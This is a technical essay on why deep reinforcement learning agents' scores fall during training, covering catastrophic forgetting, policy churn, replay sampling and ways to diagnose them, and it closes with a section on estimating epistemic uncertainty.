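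The score comparison may also slightly overstate the second agent's gains. Scores in most Atari games only go up. If the second agent's total includes the points it starts with, as the numbers for Montezuma's Revenge imply, it can hardly score lower than the episode it continues, and a few lucky points count as an improvement. A useful control would be the original agent restarted from the same state with its weights frozen.

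The rule for picking the starting state has the opposite effect. It sometimes put the second agent in a position it could not escape, and the researchers blame most of the failures on this. When they used several starting states per game, more games improved, but the median gain fell to 11.9%. They attribute the smaller gain to the greater variety of situations the agent had to handle.

So the 25% figure probably doesn't isolate how much interference hurts performance. The Montezuma's Revenge result is more convincing than the median because, in that game, the first agent had data from the later rooms, a network of the same size could represent a better solution, and longer training still didn't help.

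### What training on one stage does to the others

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference in a way that avoids most of these problems. They split each game into *contexts*, stretches of play with the same score, and trained a Rainbow agent on one context at a time. After each round, they measured how the TD errors had changed in every context. The target network was frozen during these measurements, so a rising error in another context could not come from moving targets.

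They chose two games in which the second agent had made little progress and two in which it had done well.

| Game | Second agent | Effect of training on one context |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Little progress | Errors fall in nearly all the others |
| Qbert | Little progress | Errors mostly fall, but rise consistently at the start of the game |
| Breakout | Clear progress | Errors elsewhere change unpredictably, often for the worse |
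| Montezuma's Revenge | Clear progress | Errors rise in all the others (first five contexts) |

The pattern makes sense for Pong, because a rally looks much the same at any score, and what the agent learns in one rally applies to the next. Breakout is more surprising, since the player just bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The two measurements agree in all four games, but four hand-picked games are too few to establish a general link between interference and the second agent's gains. A rise in TD error after brief training also doesn't prove that the agent loses the skill permanently.

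In Breakout, training on later contexts harmed the earlier ones more than the reverse. That fits the idea that late experience overwrites early values, but this pattern doesn't always hold. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed that training on early stages can erode skill at later ones. Their simulated robot arm could already do the last two stages of a four-stage task, unplugging a peg and pushing an object around a wall. It then had to learn the whole sequence, starting with hammering in a nail and pushing an object to a target. While training on these first stages, the agent lost its skill at the last two before it could reach them, and it ended up doing no better than an agent trained from scratch.

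When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the old behaviour on stored late-stage states, the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. They found a similar effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where they trained an agent only on Room 7 and later rooms, then had it play from the first room. With the same kind of penalty, the agent began to outperform ordinary training at about 20 million steps, just when it started to reach Room 7. Training overwrites what an agent has learned about states missing from the current data. When an agent learns a game from the beginning, these are more often early states, because late states enter the data last.

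### Which stages the agent trains on

Fedus and colleagues also plotted how often Rainbow sampled each of the first five contexts of Montezuma's Revenge during training. At first, nearly all the samples came from the first context, because the agent hadn't reached the others yet. In the middle of training it sampled all five, and later it concentrated on the last one. With more training, it swung back and forth between contexts. This pattern is close to the opposite of shuffling old and new examples, which researchers have recommended since the 1990s to prevent forgetting.

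Part of the reason is *prioritized replay*, which Rainbow uses instead of uniform sampling. It picks transitions with large TD errors more often. Suppose 90% of a buffer comes from familiar stages with TD errors around 0.1, and 10% comes from a newly discovered stage with TD errors around 2. If the chance of sampling a transition is proportional to its error, the new stage makes up 69% of the average batch.

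In principle this should correct itself, because forgotten states have large errors and should be sampled more often. But the usual implementation updates a transition's recorded error only when it samples that transition. If training on the new stage ruins an early prediction, the recorded error stays small for a while, and the transition isn't sampled more often until that error is updated. The batches can then swing back towards the early stages, which might explain some of the oscillation. Liu (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the equations for Q-learning with replay in a very simple setting and also found conditions in which prioritized replay harms learning.

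Prioritized replay can't be the whole explanation, because the basic DQN samples uniformly and its second agent still gained 17%. Fedus and colleagues point out that the contents of a uniformly sampled buffer can also shift, since an agent that reaches an unfamiliar area may dither there and generate a lot of data.

### Do bigger batches or more varied data help?

Some very large systems seem to avoid the problem. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had to learn many different subtasks in games of about 20,000 steps, yet it kept improving over ten months of training. Rohin Shah raised this example in the Alignment Newsletter after describing the Memento result as pretty strong evidence of interference in Atari games. He thought a plausible explanation was that the parts of Dota have more in common than the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. He thought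 it unlikely that the network was big enough to keep the subtasks separate, or that large-scale training eventually finds weights without interference.

Shah believed the network was relatively small, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it had about 159 million weights, roughly a hundred times as many as the 2015 DQN for Atari. That makes the capacity explanation somewhat more plausible than he thought, although spare capacity doesn't protect old values by itself.

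A commenter on the newsletter also pointed out that OpenAI Five played some of its games against older versions of itself and used enormous batches, whereas in Atari old experience disappears as the buffer turns over. Berner and colleagues confirm that OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions, to stop it from forgetting how to play against a wide range of opponents. Its largest batches contained 2,949,120 time steps, as many as about 147 full games.

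There is a good objection to the claim that late experience overwrites the values of earlier states in Montezuma's Revenge. Every episode starts in the same place, and the agent has to fetch the key and climb the ladder each time, so the training data always includes the early game. Since a single mistake there ruins the whole episode, one would expect the agent to remember it especially well.

The replay buffer holds many examples of early states but few of the wrong actions in them. The agent needs accurate Q-values for those actions too in order to choose well, but an agent that plays the early rooms well hardly ever tries them. Suppose, as an illustration, that episodes last 1,000 steps, the buffer holds a million steps, and the agent picks one of 18 joystick actions at random 1% of the time. A given moment near the start then appears in the buffer about 1,000 times, but each wrong action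 at that moment appears only 0.6 times on average (1,000 × 0.01 / 18). Training on other states can raise the predicted value of a wrong action, and often the buffer will have no example to correct it until the agent starts to make that mistake.

Batch size also matters less than the exchange suggests. A bigger random batch from the same buffer has the same average gradient with less noise. In the linear example, a batch of three million late states leads to the same weights as a batch of one. If OpenAI Five's batches prevented forgetting, their contents were probably the reason. The machines that played the games sent in data in pieces of about 34 seconds of play while the games were still going on, so a batch could mix many stages of many games. Berner and colleagues found that larger batches sped up training, but they measured playing strength, not forgetting. OpenAI Five also used PPO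 instead of Q-learning, so we can't tell from its success which difference mattered.

More recent experiments test the role of the data in settings other than that of the Memento experiment. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies PPO agents that train in many simulations at once. If all the simulations start together and each batch covers only a short stretch of time, one batch can contain only early states, the next only middle states and the next only late ones, before the simulations restart and the cycle repeats. The value estimates suffer even though the batches are huge, and the paper attributes this mainly to catastrophic forgetting. Its remedy is to start the simulations at different times so that each batch covers every stage.

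Large batches can harm Q-learning. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that larger batches led to a higher final TD error in smaller networks, while larger networks were less affected. The paper treats this as a form of overfitting, so it isn't evidence of forgetting, but it does mean that raising the batch size of a small DQN won't necessarily improve its value estimates.

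Forgetting also occurs in much larger models. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports on a language model that learned to fix software bugs by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it after step 350 of training on tasks that were no longer in the training data, and again at step 500. Between the two tests, its average reward dropped by about ten points, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from about 0.87 to about 0.70. The training statistics did not show this drop because they covered only the tasks still in use. Some of the loss came from problems with the form of the output rather than from lost knowledge of how to fix bugs. On one set of tasks, attempts that ended early because of invalid or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. The system is very different from a DQN, and its tasks were separate problems rather than stages of one game, but the old tasks had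 dropped out of the data in the same way.

There is better evidence for using more varied data than for using bigger batches. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained DQN agents that explored at random for different lengths of time. The buffer held the whole training run of 500,000 steps, because an ordinary buffer would have discarded the varied early data. Agents that explored for longer learned the best action in a larger share of the states they could reach. They performed about the same as the others during training, because most of the extra states were off the agents' usual path.

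## Why scores can fall as training continues

An agent's score can fall because late experience overwrites the values of earlier states. It can also fall because the network picks worse actions even as its predictions improve, because its highest-valued action keeps changing from one update to the next, or because its value estimates diverge. Sometimes the agent hasn't got worse, and an earlier test score was high by chance. These causes look much the same on a graph of the score.

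### From 400 to 200 in Breakout

A DQN agent can average more than 400 points in Breakout and then, after another large batch of training, average only about 200. Roderick and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, though they use the term for any drastic drop in performance after a period of learning. They point out that new users of DQN tend to expect fairly steady improvement. That expectation is reasonable for Q-learning with a table and for networks that learn from labelled examples.

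The usual remedy, which goes back to the 2015 version of DQN, is to save the weights that scored best in testing. Scores still decline, but researchers report only the peak. Roderick and colleagues trained for 50 million steps and tested the network every 250,000, so they were picking the best of 200 tests. When they evaluated their best Breakout network on 30 games, it averaged 339 points, plus or minus 86.

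Part of any such peak is luck. Suppose an agent never changes and has a true average score of 339. If its scores have a standard deviation of 86 and each test consists of 30 games, the test averages will typically be off by about 16 points, and the best of 200 tests will be about 382. Luck could therefore explain an apparent fall of about 40 points, but is very unlikely to explain a fall of 200.

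Roderick and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger falls. One is that bootstrapping with a network is unstable, because errors in the predictions feed into the targets. The 2015 version of DQN helps by limiting how strongly a single large error can change the weights, but they report that the drastic falls still happen. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments with noisy control tasks, unstable learning was the main cause of failure, which shows that this explanation is plausible. The other explanation doesn't require the predictions to get worse.

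### Better predictions, worse action

DQN learns Q-values, but the agent's behaviour depends only on which Q-value is highest. Roderick and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total error | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 3 | – | Action 2 |
| Estimates before the updates | 0 | 1 | 4 | Action 2 |
| Estimates after the updates | 2 | 1 | 2 | Action 1 |

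The updates cut the total error in half. The estimate for action 1 is now correct, and the estimate for action 2 is unchanged. But the agent now picks action 1, which is worth 1 less than action 2. It ranked the actions correctly before only because both estimates were too low by the same amount.

No estimate got worse, so this drop in score isn't forgetting. More training could reverse it by raising the estimate for action 2. But the agent now mostly takes action 1 and finds that it is worth 2, as predicted, so it gathers little new evidence about action 2.

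Small errors of this kind can add up. If every Q-value is wrong by at most *e*, the agent's choice in any one state can be worse than the best action by up to 2*e*. If it makes such a choice at every step, the total loss can reach

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, a greedy policy can lose up to 200 times *e*, the largest error in its Q-values. In CartPole, where no Q-value can exceed 100, an agent with errors of half a point could in theory lose its entire discounted return. Real agents rarely come close to this worst case, but it explains why a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

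In many Breakout states, the actions have nearly equal Q-values. The best strategy is to break through the bricks at the side, so that the ball bounces around above the wall and destroys many bricks in a row. But the ball will soon break a brick wherever the agent aims it. The benefit of aiming at the side comes much later, so it changes the Q-values only slightly.

Roderick and colleagues compared the networks with the best and worst test scores after at least 30 million steps of training. Near the start of a game, when the player could make any move and still catch the ball, each network predicted very similar Q-values for the different actions, but the two networks preferred different actions. In a second situation, where the player had to move left at once or lose the ball, the Q-values were much further apart. This fits their explanation well. But two screens can't show how much of the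 difference in score came from near-ties, because the worse network could have had much larger errors elsewhere.

### Policy churn

If near-ties are common, small updates should often change the agent's preferred action, and they do so far more often than most researchers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in 15 Atari games. They compared the current network with a copy from one update earlier and counted the states from the replay buffer in which the highest Q-value belonged to a different action.

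In Double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimated Q-values, a single update using only 32 transitions changed the preferred action in about 9% of states on average. At that rate, the preferred action in each state would change about a million times over the ten million or so updates of a full run. The rate was about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory and 192 copies playing in parallel.

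In the same study, more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. For comparison, a network the study trained to recognize handwritten digits changed its answer for the average image about ten times during all of training.

Churn is easy to confuse with forgetting, because both occur when an update on some states changes the predictions for others. To test whether shifting data causes churn, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames, then froze a copy of the policy and continued training on data from that copy alone. Churn stayed high even though the data no longer shifted. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the frozen policy collected. It dropped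 sharply only when they froze every network layer except the last.

They conclude that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. Churn also depends on the gaps between the values of different actions. A learning rule that widens these gaps by lowering the values of the worse actions reduced churn substantially.

Most of this churn seems to do no harm. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with every update. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal. In many states, the agent's choice of action hardly matters. For example, moving left does nothing while the character is falling, and going up then left often leads to the same place as left then up.

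Churn can help the agent explore, because the agent tries many different actions as its policy changes, even when none are chosen at random. In many games, Double DQN learned well with no random actions (ε = 0) after the first 2% of training. With ε still at zero, letting the slowly changing target network choose the actions removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, and performance collapsed in most games. Suppressing churn to get a smoother curve could therefore leave the agent with worse data.

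But some flips do matter. At a rate of 5%, two networks one update apart would disagree on roughly 25 of the 500 decisions in a full CartPole episode. The score stays the same if the pole is nearly upright in all 25, but the episode ends early if a network pushes right when only a left push can save the pole. These flips would probably make the score jump up and down between neighbouring checkpoints rather than cause a long decline.

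Scores decline over a long period only if errors last or build up. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how they could build up. An update unintentionally changes the values of states outside the batch, which changes the policy, and the changed policy then affects later value updates. These unintended changes, called value churn and policy churn, reinforce each other and bias what the network learns.

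The experiment with frozen data is also a reason not to blame every decline on missing data. Schaul and colleagues note that a good agent can become unstable, and even collapse, when it continues to train on fixed data from its own earlier policy. This is probably because the agent can't correct its mistakes. An agent that overrates an action will normally try it and discover the error, but here the data comes only from the frozen policy, which never tries that action.

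### Forgotten dangers

Some wrong actions lower the score far more than others. In Adventure Seeker, a hill-walking game by Lipton and colleagues, a DQN first learned to stay away from the edge but later always walked right, towards it.

The game's rules make this mistake easy to learn. Each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the reward is the player's position, so it rises right up to the edge at 1. Stepping right instead of left adds about 0.02 to the next reward. With γ at 0.99, a player who could stay near 0.95 forever would collect about 95 in discounted rewards, and a fall loses all of that. Moving right is therefore slightly better almost everywhere, but far worse in a narrow strip near the edge. Once the agent avoids that strip, nearly all its data comes from the part of the hill where moving right is better, so the network probably extends that pattern to the edge.

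An obvious solution is a large penalty for falling. According to Lipton and colleagues, this doesn't work for a typical DQN, because the penalty stops having any effect once the falls have left the replay buffer. They instead trained a second network, the *fear model*, to estimate the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It works as follows:

1. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a danger buffer. In Adventure Seeker, these are the last five or so.
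2. Other states go into a separate safe buffer.
3. The fear model trains on batches that are half danger and half safe, however rare catastrophes have become.
4. The program lowers the DQN's target in proportion to the fear model's estimate for the next state:

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here *F* is the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and λ, which was 40 in Adventure Seeker, sets the size of the penalty. The danger buffer can keep all its examples because catastrophes are rare.

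With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 episodes. The agents also did far better in CartPole, where the ordinary DQN had settled into a constant rate of failures, but the researchers had to extend the danger period to 20 steps. In some runs with a shorter period, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to prevent it.

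Sampling the catastrophes more often didn't help an ordinary DQN, possibly because replaying a fall only teaches the network that the last action before it was bad. By that point, the agent may have had no good action left.

The fear model's success doesn't prove that forgetting caused the falls, because its penalty also gives the agent an earlier and clearer signal, which can help even when there is nothing to forget. In Freeway, where the ordinary DQN never scored a point, adding the fear model led to rapid improvement. A better test would run the same fear model with a danger buffer that discards old examples. If the falls came back, it would be much clearer that keeping those examples had prevented them.

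The agent's remaining random actions could also explain CartPole's constant failure rate. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested that explanation in Pong with a different algorithm, A3C, which learns action probabilities directly and has no replay buffer. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A separate program blocked every such move and penalized the agent, so the researchers counted attempts.

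They varied two things. The agent either drew its actions at random from its learned probabilities or always took the most probable action, and learning was either on or off. These were the numbers of attempted catastrophes per episode:

| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice can't be the main cause, because attempts increased when it was removed and learning continued. Turning off learning reduced attempts with or without random choice. In an ordinary A3C agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

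Saunders and colleagues see this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. It is good evidence that continued learning causes the problem, but turning off learning stops every change to the weights, including churn, so the test can't show that forgetting in particular is the cause. The network might also have been frozen at a good moment, so it would be better to repeat the test with snapshots from many points in training.

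Plotting the probability of a catastrophic action against the time since the last penalty could separate the two explanations. If the agent is forgetting, the probability should rise gradually during long stretches without a penalty and drop after the next one. Churn should produce jumps that are mostly unrelated to the last penalty. Forgetting might also explain the high rate in the lower left of the table. An agent that acts at random will sometimes try the bad action while its probability is still low and be penalized early, whereas the other agent never tries it until it has become the preferred action.

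### The best experience and the average policy

In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) found that agents often perform much worse than in their own best episodes. He trained DQN and PPO agents on Atari games, simplified versions of them and simulated robots, with four random seeds each. He then compared each learned policy's average return with that of the best 5% of the experience it had generated. In many of the harder tasks, the return from the best experience was two to three times the policy's average.

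He also made the comparison using only recent experience, which for DQN means the contents of the replay buffer. Measured from the untrained agent's score on five representative Atari games, the policies achieved only about a third of what their best experience did, whether he used the best experience ever or the best recent experience. In many tasks, the gap did not shrink with more training. An exploration bonus improved the scores but widened the gap, and larger networks also widened it. There was hardly any gap in HalfCheetah, an easy simulated running task.

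In this case, much of the good experience was still in the buffer, but the policy didn't match it. The simplest account of forgetting, in which the agent loses what it learned from good experience after that experience leaves the buffer, doesn't easily explain this.

An agent's best 5% of games score higher than its average. The Breakout network, for example, averaged 339 points. If its scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 86, its best 5% of games would average about 516, or 1.5 times as much, without any failure to learn. The gap could be larger in games where a few lucky episodes score very highly.

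Berseth partly answers this objection with games that contain no randomness, where an agent could repeat its best episode by playing the same actions, so the higher score was possible. The learned policies still usually fell short, but part of the shortfall came from the random actions of epsilon-greedy exploration, which interrupted good sequences of play. In the simplified Breakout, the policy came close to the best 5% when it always took the action with the highest Q-value.

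The comparison also doesn't distinguish losing a skill from never having learned it. An agent that reaches a high score once by accident has good experience but may never have had a good policy. Showing forgetting would require an earlier checkpoint that could reach the high score reliably.

### A coding agent and its retired tasks

The October 2026 report *Arctic-SWE* includes that kind of comparison for the bug-fixing language model that lost about ten points of average reward on tasks no longer in its training data. During training, the four-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times, and the program permanently retired any task the model solved all eight times. By step 350, it had retired 44% of the 7,500 tasks.

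A task can be retired by luck, since a model that solves it 80% of the time has a 17% chance of solving it eight times in a row. A low score on retired tasks could therefore mean that the model had never mastered them. To rule this out, the researchers tested the step-350 model on 300 retired tasks from each of three collections. It scored about 0.95 out of 1, so it had mastered nearly all of them. At step 500, the model scored about 0.85 on the same tasks.

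The rise in malformed output explains only part of this loss. On one of the three collections, there were 25 more malformed attempts out of 1,200, each scoring −1 where a success would have scored 1. If all 25 would otherwise have succeeded, they account for about four of the ten points. The remaining six or more points most likely come from a reduced ability to fix the bugs.

The training score couldn't show the drop in performance on retired tasks because it counted them all as solved. At step 450, the reported score was 0.614, of which 0.48 came from retired tasks that the model had not attempted since their retirement. The model averaged 0.258 on the tasks still in training. If its average on the retired tasks had already dropped to 0.85, the true overall score would have been about 0.54.

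A model can get substantially worse at new problems while its reported score barely falls. Between steps 250 and 450, the score fell by 3.4%, while the model's success rate on a separate test of new problems fell by 13.4%.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation here either. The researchers repeated the experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model and the same settings. By step 350, 41% of the tasks had been retired, mostly the same ones as with the smaller model, but the larger model's scores on them fell by only 0.3 to 1.3 points by step 500. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep its old skills while it learned the remaining hard tasks. That is plausible, but they compared only two models and did not test this explanation directly.

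*Arctic-SWE* also describes a case where the score collapsed although no tasks had disappeared. The researchers repeatedly trained the smaller model on just 160 tasks. With one publicly available training method, its success rate climbed to about 70% and then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. One cause they identified was that the surrounding software helped the model recover from malformed commands, so when an attempt containing such commands succeeded, the training rewarded them too.

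Fixes to the training system and stricter rules for earning a reward raised the success rate to about 96% after more than 200 passes. Someone who saw only the original curve could easily have diagnosed forgetting and added old data, even though the training data already included it.

A simple formula in the report describes how gains and losses combine. If a model learns unsolved tasks at rate *g* and loses solved ones at rate *d*, the share it has mastered levels off at

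$$\frac{g}{g+d}$$

A model that learns 10% of the unsolved tasks in each pass but loses 2% of the solved ones levels off at a score of 83%. If the loss rate later rises to 5%, the score falls to 67%, even though the model still learns 10% of the unsolved tasks in each pass.

### Telling the causes apart

A falling curve alone doesn't reveal whether the agent lost knowledge, let alone why. It doesn't even reveal whether the agent's value estimates became less accurate, as the two-action example shows. The following controls help separate the main explanations. They all require checkpoints from before and after the fall, and random exploration should be off during the tests.

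| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | Test both checkpoints again on many new episodes | Most of the difference disappears |
| Policy churn | Test several checkpoints a few updates apart | Scores jump up and down, and some match the old level |
| Value divergence | Compare predicted Q-values with the returns the agent then collects | Predictions far exceed the returns, even on current training data |
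| Forgetting | Continue from the earlier checkpoint with and without old data | Errors on the old states grow mainly in the copy without old data |

Noise is worth checking first because the check requires no further training. With a standard deviation of 86 points, as in the Breakout example, a 20-point difference between checkpoints equals two standard errors only after about 150 games per checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint also needs a fresh test if the researchers chose it for its high score.

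The test for churn works only if the checkpoints are close together. Researchers often save one every few hundred thousand steps, and at that spacing a brief dip can look the same as a lasting decline. If ten checkpoints from the same short stretch of training all score badly, churn between single updates isn't enough to explain the low scores. Churn could still have started the decline through the chain of effects that Tang and Berseth describe.

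Comparing a copy trained with old data to one trained without it takes the most work. Both copies should get the same number of updates, with several random seeds, and the old data should include wrong actions as well as right ones. A third copy with learning switched off is also worth running as a baseline, since any fall in its score can only be noise.

If both learning copies get worse by the same amount, missing data isn't the cause, and the next things to check are the targets, the reward signal and loss of plasticity. The causes can also occur together. For example, if forgetting has made the agent's preferences among actions easier to reverse, both the forgetting test and the churn test will be positive.

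## What epistemic uncertainty is and when data must reduce it

Ideally, an agent that forgets what it knew about some states would also become more uncertain about them. Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to fall as training goes on. A theorem supports this expectation for an ideal learner, but applying it to a neural network requires several more assumptions.

### The spread of a posterior

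Measuring epistemic uncertainty starts with a *prior*, the probabilities a learner assigns to the possible answers before it sees any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*, the updated probabilities for those answers. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the posterior, and the simplest measure of that spread is the variance.

As an illustration, suppose an agent wants to know the average return from one state under a fixed policy. Its prior for that average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each return it observes is the true average plus independent noise, also with variance 1. After *n* returns, the posterior variance is

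$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

This is because *precisions* (one divided by the variance) add, and here the prior and each return contribute a precision of 1. The variance is 0.5 after one return, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. The aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in a single return, stays at 1.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more general formula for linear regression with *p* uncorrelated features:

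$$\frac{p}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

Here σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient and σ² is the noise variance. With one feature and both variances equal to 1, this reduces to the formula above. Uncertainty falls with more data. It rises with more parameters because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

### A surprise can widen the posterior

In these formulas, the variance depends only on how many observations there are. An outlandish return reduces it exactly as much as an ordinary one, because the model treats the noise level as known. Other models don't work this way, but there is a general result for the average case. If θ is the unknown quantity, *D* the data so far and *y* the next observation, then

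$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid D, y)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid D) - \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid D, y]\right)$$

The expected variance after the new observation equals the current variance minus the variance of the updated mean. Since no variance is negative, uncertainty cannot rise on average.

The proof uses the fact that a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Averaged over all the values *y* might take, the mean of θ² stays the same, but the square of the updated mean is larger than the square of the current mean by the variance of the updated mean. The variance of θ therefore falls by that amount on average. In the example with returns, the first return *y* has variance 2 (1 from the prior and 1 from the noise) and moves the estimate to *y*/2. The updated mean therefore has variance 1/2, and the variance of θ falls from 1 to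 1/2.

A single observation can still raise the variance. Suppose an agent has tried a jump eight times and succeeded every time, and that it began by considering every success rate equally likely. Its posterior is the distribution Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.0082. The ninth attempt could go two ways:

| Ninth attempt | Probability according to the agent | New mean | New variance |
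|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.0069 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.0124 |
| Weighted average | | 0.900 | 0.0074 |

One failure raises the variance by half, and three successes in a row then bring it back to just below 0.0082. The variance should rise, because the failure is evidence against the success rates near 1 that had seemed most likely.

The average in the last row uses the agent's own probabilities. If the true success rate is 0.5 and the agent has been lucky, the variance after the ninth attempt will average 0.0096, which is higher than before that attempt. So the theorem means that an exact learner's uncertainty never increases on average under its own probabilities. Its uncertainty can still increase often if its early data were misleading.

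For classification, researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the model's right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. Fellaji and colleagues prove that this measure cannot rise on average either, provided the observations are independent once the parameters are fixed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives a stronger result for large datasets. Mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* if the model is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the truth, and some technical conditions hold.

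### How networks estimate it

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights, so researchers use substitutes. The four common ones measure different things.

The most popular is *ensemble spread*. One trains *K* networks on the same data from different random starting weights and takes the variance of their predictions:

$$u^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2$$

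Here $\bar{Q}$ is the average prediction. If three networks predict 20, 22 and 27, the average is 23 and the spread is about 8.7. For class probabilities, the usual measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives heads a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the result is 0.53 bits. If both give it 50%, the result is zero, and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

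Ensemble spread measures disagreement between networks. Three networks that all predict 60 for a state worth 90 have a spread of zero.

Jain and Bates investigated why ensemble members disagree. They trained ensembles on the original data and on randomly reweighted versions of it, to imitate drawing a fresh dataset. On four tasks with photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the uncertainty due to the choice of data was only 0.2 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty due to randomness in training. The members of an ordinary ensemble share the same data, so their spread measures only how much the result depends on that randomness. Jain and Bates think ensembles work because they capture this larger part of an uncertainty estimate that becomes correct as the data grow. But the proof that it becomes correct assumes a well-specified model with identifiable parameters, which they concede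 looks tenuous for deep networks.

*Dropout sampling* uses a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If it stays on afterwards, the same input gives a slightly different prediction each time. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made 50 predictions per image and split the total variance into two parts:

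$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{\sigma}_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here *T* is the number of predictions and $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The epistemic part measures how sensitive the prediction is to missing units, so it depends partly on the chosen dropout rate.

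*Evidential networks* output the parameters of a distribution over possible answers, so one prediction is enough. In the version used by Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, the two uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Epistemic uncertainty is thus the aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν, where ν plays the same role as 1 + *n* in the example with returns. But the program doesn't count observations. The network learns ν, like its other outputs, by minimizing a loss, so the uncertainty estimate depends on how much evidence the network has learned to output.

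The last method needs no rewards or Q-values. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to copy its outputs on the states the agent visits. A large copying error suggests an unfamiliar state. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be large: too little similar data, randomness in the target, a model that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find a good fit. Copying a fixed network removes the randomness, and suitable designs for both networks ensure that the copy can represent the target. Errors from too little data and from imperfect training remain.

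They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by training the copying network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of examples of that digit in the training set rose. But the total number of training images stayed fixed, so the test can't separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of their larger share. The copying error measures unfamiliarity, so it can be low for a screen the agent knows very well even when the agent has little idea what an untried action there is worth.

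### From more training to less uncertainty

Rajakrishnan and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty to decide which transitions to store twice, because it "can be reduced by training an ML model further". They say earlier in the paper that the training data should be varied. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, where they say that uncertainty falls during training as the agent "collects more diverse experiences". Their simulated car receives expert advice when its uncertainty is high compared with recent values, so the method could still work if uncertainty rose overall.

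The step from more training to less epistemic uncertainty relies on four premises:

1. Training adds data that are relevant to the prediction.
2. The learner keeps what earlier data taught it.
3. Exact updating on a well-specified model reduces uncertainty in expectation.
4. The estimate tracks the true posterior.

If all four are true, the estimate should fall on average. Only the third is a theorem.

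### New data, repeated data and extra gradient steps

Training presumably adds relevant data, because a reinforcement learning agent keeps collecting new transitions instead of learning from a fixed dataset, and most of them come from the states that matter most for its task.

But "more training" can mean new data, repeated data or extra gradient steps, and only new data should change an exact Bayesian learner's posterior. With the CartPole settings described earlier, a transition appears in about 128 batches before it leaves the buffer. An exact learner given the same return 128 times would keep its posterior variance at 1/2. If it treated the copies as 128 separate returns, its variance would fall to 1/129, making it far too confident.

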